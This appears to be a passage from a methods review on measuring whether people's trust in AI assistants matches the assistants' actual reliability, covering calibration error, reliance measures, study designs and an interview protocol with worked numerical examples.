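Most researchers set the system's error rate themselves, so they don't need to estimate it. Among the 96 studies that Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed, only a few measured a system's capabilities or kept them fixed. The others manipulated them, usually by changing how often the system was right. One study gave different groups systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Another had the same people use a system whose reliability fell from 100% to 67%, then 50%, then 0%.

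But an error rate that researchers choose applies to their experiment, not to a real product. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), participants predicted which university students would drop out, with an AI's help. Ordinary machine learning models got more than 95% of these cases right, which would have left participants little to add. The researchers therefore simulated an AI that got 11 of 15 cases right (73%). They chose its four errors at random, so participants couldn't learn which kinds of student it misjudged. A real assistant may be good at summaries and bad at citations, and an experiment with random errors can't test whether users notice that.

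Some researchers tell participants how accurate the system is. Ventura and colleagues explained their system's overall accuracy before participants judged its predictions about skin lesions. Participants who then estimate the accuracy may partly be remembering what they read.

Grading a user's own conversations avoids these problems, because the answers come from the real product and the user's real work. But grading is slow and often needs an expert, and the conversations may be confidential. Many questions also have no single correct answer, a problem that Raees and Papangelis raise for generative AI in general. And people don't ask an assistant to do things they think it can't do. If the policy analyst never gives it arithmetic because she expects mistakes, the researcher can't tell from her conversations whether she undertrusts it there.

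*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) proposes grouping a model's answers by its stated confidence in each one, then having people grade a representative sample from each group. Confidence tends to be higher for correct answers, so it is useful for sorting, but it can't replace the grading. On one benchmark, all eight models tested were overconfident on average, by as much as 59.6 percentage points.

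Suppose the analyst has received 200 answers, and the assistant was very confident in 150 of them and less confident in 50. The researcher grades 20 from each group and finds that 19 and 10 are right. The estimate for all 200 is

0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 50% = 84%

Treating the 40 graded answers as one sample would give 72.5%, which is too low because the less confident answers make up half of the sample but only a quarter of all answers.

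The remaining option is a test that resembles the user's work, such as 100 requests for citations on the analyst's usual subjects. Researchers can include tasks she avoids, and rerun the test whenever the company updates the model. Making the test similar enough is difficult, because scores depend on both the questions and the prompt. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), a small version of GPT-4o answered 85% of 5,000 trivia questions correctly. It answered only 63% correctly on a subset of 336, chosen so that the model's confidence ranged evenly from low to high. GPT-3.5 answered 63% of a set of exam questions correctly when it saw only the question, and 71% when the prompt also contained five examples.

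A general benchmark is even further from users' actual work. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that tracks the gap between a user's trust and its own trustworthiness during a conversation. The chatbot estimates its trustworthiness starting from a general benchmark score, which they list as one of the design's faults because the score may have little to do with the user's task.

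### Asking for a number that can be compared

The user's belief has to be in the same units as the measured reliability, so the simplest question is "Of 10 such answers, how many are right?" This is a little coarse, since someone who believes 85% has to say 8 or 9, and a 5-point gap for one person could therefore just be rounding. Asking about 100 answers allows finer estimates, but people may not have beliefs that fine.

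Trust ratings given as percentages can be compared with a robot's measured reliability only if the questions are about reliability. In 2016 K. E. Schaefer published a trust scale for robots that is answered entirely in percentages. HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* lists its 40 items, which begin "What % of the time will this robot…". A researcher could check "have errors" or "function successfully" against a record of what the robot did, but it is harder to see how anyone would check "friendly", "conscious" or "know the difference between friend and foe". If a person's answers averaged 80% and the robot completed 60% of its tasks, the 20-point difference would not be overtrust in any useful sense. The database's reviewers also point out that the paper doesn't define trust or report the scale's consistency.

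The chatbot by Ding and colleagues has a similar problem. It scores the user's trust and its own trustworthiness from 0 to 1 and subtracts one from the other. The trust score depends mostly on whether the user accepts the chatbot's outputs, and less on ratings. The trustworthiness score comes from an observer's judgments about events in the conversation, which Ding and colleagues say don't measure output quality. The difference between the scores could be zero even if the user knows nothing about how often the chatbot is right.

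Questions about a single answer can also be ambiguous. Warren and colleagues asked people to rate a chatbot's response from 1 ("completely inaccurate") to 5 ("completely accurate"). A 4 could mean that the response is probably right, or that it is definitely right apart from one mistake, and the difference matters for calibration.

People who have no idea how reliable an assistant is may say 50% to mean "who knows?", but the researcher will read this as a belief that half of the answers are wrong. Suppose 70 of 100 users think that 90% of the assistant's citations are right, and the other 30 have no idea and say 50%. The average is 78%. If 80% of the citations are right, the group looks almost perfectly calibrated, although most of its members overtrust the assistant by 10 points and the rest have no opinion.

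Answering "five out of ten" to mean "I don't know" distorts the comparison most when the assistant's actual reliability is near 50%, because the answer then counts as perfectly calibrated. Experimenters often choose that figure. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), for example, showed each participant four correct and four incorrect answers, although it had a different problem. It measured agreement with "I trust the AI system's outputs" on a seven-point scale, which doesn't use the same units as measured reliability. Researchers can offer "I don't know" as an option, or ask everyone who answers five whether they mean about half or aren't sure. They should then report the "don't know" answers separately instead of dropping them, since not knowing how reliable an assistant is can be a problem in itself.

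Another solution is to calculate perceived reliability from people's judgements of individual answers instead of asking them for a percentage. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants judged whether each of an AI's answers was correct, and the researchers calculated the share each person judged correct. If someone judges 17 out of 20 answers correct, the AI's perceived reliability for that person is 85%. This method requires showing people many answers, and it measures their opinion of those answers rather than their existing general impression of the AI.

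### What people think language models know

The best-known comparison of this kind for language models is a set of experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025. In the main experiments, 301 people in the US each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini trivia questions. Most participants couldn't have answered the exam questions on their own, so they had to judge from the explanation.

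The researchers summarised the results with two measures. Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by the probability people gave them, and compares the average probability in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |average probability − share correct|

Suppose the analyst puts the chance of being right at 90% for each of 30 answers, of which 20 are right, and at 60% for each of another 10, of which seven are right. The gaps between stated trust and actual accuracy are 23.3 and 10 percentage points, and their average, weighted by the number of answers, is 20 points. Like the mean absolute gap, this measure doesn't show whether the analyst trusted the assistant too much or too little.

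The second measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The analyst's AUC is 0.49 if ties count as half, so her ratings were no better than guessing at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

Steyvers and colleagues calculated both measures for people and for the models' own confidence, which they took from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers. Participants never saw these probabilities.

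| Model | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, people | AUC, model | AUC, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.4 points | 26.4 points | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 15.4 points | 29.1 points | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 14.1 points | 16.5 points | 0.78 | 0.59 |

On the exam questions, people's estimates were off by well over 25 points, mainly because they overestimated how often the models were right. Participants could barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Those who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly had about the same calibration error for GPT-3.5 as the rest (28.9 points compared with 29.2).

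The gap on trivia questions was much smaller, and some of it may come from how the researchers chose the questions. A participant who expected 85% accuracy would have been right about the original 5,000 questions but 22 points too high for the 336 used in the experiment. Question selection can't explain much of the gap on the exam questions, where PaLM 2's accuracy was about the same on the selected questions (50%) as on the full set (51%). These models are also long out of date. Current models answer far more of such questions correctly, which leaves less room to overestimate them, so the 26-point gap is not a reliable measure of overtrust today.

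Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the second set of experiments, the researchers asked the models for long explanations, short ones or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers without any. A researcher who asks "how many of 10 are right?" may therefore get a higher number from users of a wordier assistant, even if it makes the same mistakes as a terser one.

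The wording of an explanation also affected people's estimates, which were lower for answers that began with "I am not sure" than for those that began with "I am sure". When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, the calibration error for GPT-3.5 fell from 26.4 to 15.0 points. The researchers got this result by selecting existing cases in which the wording happened to match, not by running a new experiment, and they tuned the cut-offs on the same data. The average error across all the cut-offs they tried was 20.3 points, which probably gives a fairer estimate of the benefit.

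Better-calibrated trust did not lead to better answers. Participants also answered the exam questions themselves after seeing the model's choice, and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. They could sometimes tell that an answer was wrong, but they didn't know which of the other three was right.

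Steyvers and colleagues measured opinions of individual answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied how trust changes over several conversations. In their first experiment, 123 students answered questions about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with a language model. The model argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and the students learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, the model always disagreed with them.

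| | Always right | Right half of the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted the model's answer in the fifth conversation | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| "How often was it incorrect?" (1 to 7) | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Likely to follow its advice in a real situation (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

The students' ratings of how often the model was wrong followed the manipulation closely. Their ratings of whether they would follow its advice were almost the same for a model that was always right and one that was right half the time. This favours asking about errors directly, although a rating of 4.6 out of 7 can't be read as a percentage. After the model had been wrong four times in a row, 61% of the students still took its advice. About 40% would have switched by chance, because the researchers had chosen a question each student was unsure about.

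In a series of four experiments, Jones and colleagues report that people who received feedback followed the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. People without feedback followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, so they had learned nothing useful about which to follow. The model had instructions to argue as persuasively as it could, including for false answers. Ordinary assistants don't have such instructions, so their errors may be less convincing.

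### Counting appropriate reliance

Behaviour can be compared with reliability without asking anybody for a percentage. The usual method has people answer a question, see the AI's answer, and then give a final one. The comparison starts with the cases in which only one of them was right at first. Raees and Papangelis, who reviewed 22 studies, describe two measures:

- relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer
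- relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer

Suppose the analyst answers 100 yes-or-no questions in this way. She is wrong and the assistant right in 40 cases, and she switches in 30 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 30 / 40, or 0.75. She is right and the assistant wrong in 20 cases, and she keeps her answer in 8 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 8 / 20, or 0.40. She accepts most of the assistant's corrections when she is wrong, but she also abandons most of her correct answers when it disagrees.

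The analyst switched in 75% of the cases where switching was right and kept her own answer in 40% (8 of 20) of the cases where switching was wrong, so her scores are 0.75 and 0.40. Someone who switched at random 70% of the time would score about 0.70 and 0.30. The two scores of anyone who switches regardless of the advice's quality add up to about 1. The analyst's add up to 1.15, so she can tell good advice from bad only slightly better than chance. This result is uncertain because the sample is small, and the margin of error for 8 out of 20 is about 21 percentage points.

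Older measures also count cases in which the person and the assistant agreed from the start. Suppose she and the assistant were both right in another 30 cases and both wrong in the last 10, and that she never changed her mind when they agreed.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | (30 + 12 + 30 + 10) / 100 | 82% |
| Switching when they disagreed | (30 + 12) / 60 | 70% |
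| Overreliance: final answer follows wrong advice | (12 + 10) / 30 | 73% |
| Underreliance: final answer rejects correct advice | 10 / 70 | 14% |
| Correct final answers | (30 + 8 + 30) / 100 | 68% |

Overreliance is higher here than the 60% of correct answers she gave up, because it includes 10 mistakes she would have made without the assistant. Her final accuracy was 68%, well above the 50% she managed alone but slightly below the assistant's 70%, which she would have matched by accepting every answer. That would have been efficient, but her relative self-reliance would have been 0, so appropriate reliance and good results don't always go together.

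Researchers haven't settled on one approach to measuring reliance. In the review, ten studies counted over- and underreliance across all cases, ten used relative AI reliance and self-reliance, and two used a method that also separates helpful from harmful influence by the AI. Sixteen reported plain accuracy.

All of this is hard to apply to a deployed assistant. The two relative measures need the person's own first answer, and most people ask an assistant because they don't have one yet. A report summary also can't be marked simply right or wrong, as a yes-or-no answer can. Twenty of the 22 studies used people without relevant expertise, and seven simulated the AI.

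Asking for a first answer may change how people behave. Spillner and colleagues randomly assigned participants either to decide before seeing the AI's prediction or to see it immediately. Those who decided first had about 1.6 times the odds of accepting a wrong prediction. An earlier experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues found the opposite, so the direction of the effect seems to depend on the task. A reliance score from the two-step method may therefore not apply to people who see the assistant's answer straight away.

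### When trust and reliance come apart

Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust scores don't show whether reliance is appropriate. A person can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them, including when both are wrong. This argument concerns what the scores record and doesn't establish how closely they are related to reliance in practice. If they predicted reliance well, researchers wouldn't need to observe behaviour.

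In the workflow experiment by Spillner and colleagues, 298 people filled in a trust scale after the 15 decisions. Their scores correlated at .25 both with how often they had agreed with the AI and with how often they had switched when it disagreed with them. Trust scores thus accounted for about 6% of the variance in each measure of reliance. People who felt they knew little about the subject reported less trust but followed the AI's advice just as often as everyone else.

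The true relationship may be stronger than .25, because 15 decisions are a poor sample of someone's behaviour. Participants agreed with the AI 73% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points across participants. If every participant had a 73% chance of agreeing on each case, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 11.4 points. Some cases were presumably easier than others, which would reduce the role of luck somewhat, but much of the difference between participants was probably noise that no trust scale could predict. The result shows that a trust score is a bad substitute for watching what people do over 15 decisions, but it is weaker evidence that trust hardly matters for reliance over a year.

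Interviews can explain why someone relies on an assistant they don't trust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, eight graduate students in computer science compared explanations of electrical engineering problems, some from humans and some from AI. They doubted the AI's accuracy but said they used it a lot, because it was available at any hour and nobody would judge them for asking. One said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". They trusted teaching assistants more but avoided them for fear of looking incompetent. Eight students from one field can't show how common this is, and the researchers relied on the students' accounts of their habits.

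People can be quite wrong about their habits. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared how people said they would like to complete tasks with how they then completed them. Participants used AI significantly more than they had said they would in all four task categories. Almost nobody planned to use it to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did. A statement such as "I always check the citations" therefore doesn't measure reliance.

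The students' reasons are just as much a problem for measuring trust by what people do instead of what they say. If people use an assistant because it is private and available at any hour, frequent use isn't evidence that they think it is right. Wischnewski and colleagues make the same point about experiments in which people could hand work over to a machine, since some may have done so to reduce their workload.

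The stakes matter as well. Suppose that checking an answer takes *c* minutes and always reveals an error, and that an error nobody catches costs *L* minutes. If a user believes that a share *b* of answers are right, checking is worthwhile when

(1 − *b*) × *L* > *c*

An analyst believes that 95% of the assistant's summaries are right, but she would lose an hour if an error reached a published briefing. Her expected loss from not checking a summary is 0.05 × 60, or 3 minutes, so a 2-minute check is worthwhile. Her colleague believes that only 60% of the facts the assistant gives him for a brainstorming session are right, but he would lose 2 minutes to an error and a check takes 5. His expected loss is 0.4 × 2, or 0.8 minutes, so he doesn't check. A researcher who took checking as a sign of distrust would wrongly conclude that he trusts the assistant more than she does.

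In experiments, researchers could hold the stakes and the effort of checking constant and attribute the remaining differences in reliance to trust. Outside the laboratory, they would have to ask people how serious the consequences of an error would be for them and how long checking takes. Reliance data would still be worth collecting, because accepting a false citation does the same harm whether the person trusted the assistant or lacked the time to check.

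### A question sequence

An interview can collect what the comparison needs in a few minutes if it asks about one task at a time. For the analyst, it might go like this:

| Step | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name a task | What did you use the assistant for most last month? | Finding citations for briefings |
| Estimate | Of every 10 citations it gave you, how many were right? | 8 |
| Give the basis | How do you know? | She looks up the ones that seem odd |
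| Describe an error | What was the last mistake you found? | A paper with real authors and an invented title |
| Compare | The researcher grades 80 randomly chosen citations from that month | 52 are right |

Participants give their estimate before the probes, because the probes could change it. All the questions cover the same month as the graded citations, so later updates to the assistant don't affect the comparison.

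The measured reliability is 52 / 80, or 65%, so the analyst overtrusts the assistant's citations by 15 points. With 80 citations, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the gap is between roughly 5 and 25 points. Her third answer suggests that the gap arose because she checks only citations that look wrong and so misses false ones that look plausible.

The researcher has to define a "right" citation before asking for the estimate. Suppose that 72 of the 80 citations refer to a real paper, but only 52 of those papers support the claim. The assistant is 90% reliable if the paper only has to exist, and the analyst's estimate of 80% undertrusts it by 10 points. If the paper must also support the claim, reliability falls to 65% and the same estimate overtrusts it by 15 points. If the researcher applies this stricter standard but the analyst was only thinking of whether the papers exist, her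 "overtrust" is partly a misunderstanding. A probe such as "What would count as a wrong citation?" would reveal this.

Interviewers for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) asked participants to recall occasions when ChatGPT had been wrong and explain how they could tell. Most thought they could generally tell whether an answer was accurate, especially on subjects they knew. Grading the ChatGPT answers they had judged would have tested that belief.

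To find out how many errors the analyst had noticed, the researcher shows her the 28 wrong citations from the graded sample, mixed with some correct ones, and asks which she had already found to be wrong. The correct ones are there so that she can't just claim to have known about them all. If she picks out seven of the wrong citations, she had noticed about a quarter of the errors, which explains how she can check citations and still believe that eight in ten are right.
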